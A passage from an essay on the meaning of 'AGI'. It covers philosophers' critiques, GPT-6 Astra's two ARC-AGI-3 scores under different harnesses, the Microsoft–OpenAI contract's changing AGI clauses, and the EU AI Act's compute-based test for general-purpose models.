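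Their alternative is no more precise. They suggest that if the field must have a single goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". Almost everyone can accept that goal, including people who disagree about what to build, so it could also produce an illusion of consensus.

Other critics object that the word doesn't refer to anything. In October 2025 Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things released. Chemists abandoned the idea when they found they could explain burning better with oxygen. Vallor thinks scientists can likewise explain more by studying separate capabilities. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had earlier told Scientific American that there is no general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She pointed out that abilities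 can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly, partly because their minds are changing so fast.

4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a physicist's blog post, grants most of this but defends the word by comparing AGI to a word processor. Handling words involves many separate abilities, and no scientist needs a theory of "word processing" as a single thing. But everybody knows what a word processor is, and word processors changed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. Similarly, AGI could be a product that covers enough intellectual tasks for employers to stop hiring people to do them.

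The reply succeeds against Vallor, because a useful category of product need not correspond to anything in the mind. But it depends on the empirical claim that many intellectual tasks "come bundled together", so that one technology could take over a large group of them. In METR's estimates for July 2025, the best models were far better at reasoning and programming than at operating a computer through its screen. If that kind of gap persists, machines may take over intellectual work in pieces, without a recognisable product called AGI ever arriving.

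A more modest defence of the word is that people need some shared term, however rough, to plan for machines that could do most of what people do. A coastal town can prepare for "a big storm" by stocking sandbags and deciding who will check on elderly residents, without agreeing on a wind speed. Similarly, a labour ministry can ask what would happen to pensions if AGI arrived, and having to settle the definition first would delay that work.

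The defence holds as long as nothing happens automatically when the event occurs. The town closes its bridge at a stated wind speed, not "when there is a big storm", because a lorry driver and the bridge keeper may disagree about whether there is one. Similarly, "AGI" is good enough for deciding that a ministry should have a plan, but the plan has to refer to things officials can observe, such as the share of clerical vacancies that employers have stopped filling.

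### GPT-6 Astra and two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in the series Chollet began. A system has to explore unfamiliar games, infer their rules and goals, and plan its moves without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Success on it is therefore better evidence that a system has learned something new than success on olympiad problems, which models can practise on.

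In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports two scores for the model. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. With the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. With the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

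The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

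Both of Astra's scores are defensible. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, so the Standard harness puts a model at an unusual disadvantage by discarding everything except its notes. But the harness treats every company's model alike, so it is fairer for comparing them. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

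The tighter definitions don't settle which score to use. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids. They call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a very long working memory to make up for a model's inability to store new memories, and warn that people can mistake the result for real breadth.

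OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The announcement quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark in efficiency, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize declined to claim that Astra was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further and disputed that it was AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that month.

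All three could be right. OpenAI's claim was about a benchmark, and a system can reach the top of a benchmark without being AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote with many others, would require Astra to get full marks on all ten components. A set of games can't show whether it will remember next week what a user tells it today.

"Astra has reached human-level general intelligence" is too vague to check. A version with an explicit scope would be: "In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 when its software preserved its reasoning and condensed long histories, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes." This is longer and less exciting, but a reader can check every part of it. Someone who wants to conclude from it that Astra could learn an unfamiliar office job clearly still has to explain why a system that learns these games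 quickly would also learn the job, where there may be no score and mistakes may go unnoticed for months.

### In a contract

Microsoft and OpenAI used the term "AGI" in a contract years before anyone agreed on its meaning. Their original agreement gave Microsoft rights only to technology OpenAI developed before AGI, and it let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been reached. Billions of dollars could therefore have depended on how the board interpreted a term that OpenAI's Charter defines only loosely.

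The companies later chose a standard that was easier to measure but had almost nothing to do with generality. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports from December 2024 that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. A machine that could do everything a person can might also fail the test if competitors sold similar machines cheaply.

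In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. A panel is less likely than either company to choose a convenient meaning, but its members would still have had to decide what "AGI" meant.

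In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again and seem to have removed most of the provisions that depended on the term AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a total limit, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The companies replaced the definition of AGI with dates, even though they had more reason than anyone to find a workable one.

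### In European law

The European Union's AI Act uses a different term, "general-purpose AI model". The Act defines it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its developer puts it on the market, and can be built into a variety of other systems. Companies that provide such models have legal duties, including documenting how they trained them, so AI companies need to know whether the definition covers their models.

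"Significant generality" is no easier to measure than general intelligence. In July 2025 the European Commission therefore published guidelines with a rough two-part test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video.

A developer can estimate the training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7 × 10²³ operations. This model is small by current standards, but it is well inside the definition if it generates text. The Act also sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and imposes further duties.

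Both parts of the Commission's test are proxies for how many tasks a model can do, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it, because its range is too narrow. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it displays significant generality. In those cases, someone has to judge the model against the Act's vague wording.

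The proxies are crude, but they suit their purpose. A company can estimate the computation before it starts training, but it could not know in advance how a panel of psychologists would grade the finished model. A mistake also does limited harm, since a company that wrongly falls under the definition mainly has to do extra paperwork.

The same test would be useless as evidence of general intelligence. A model that can only turn captions into pictures may count as general-purpose under the guidelines, but nobody would conclude from this that it could learn to run a shipping office. A company can truthfully tell its customers that European law classes its model as "general-purpose", but a customer who concludes that the model is generally intelligent has made the same mistake as in the argument from mathematics.
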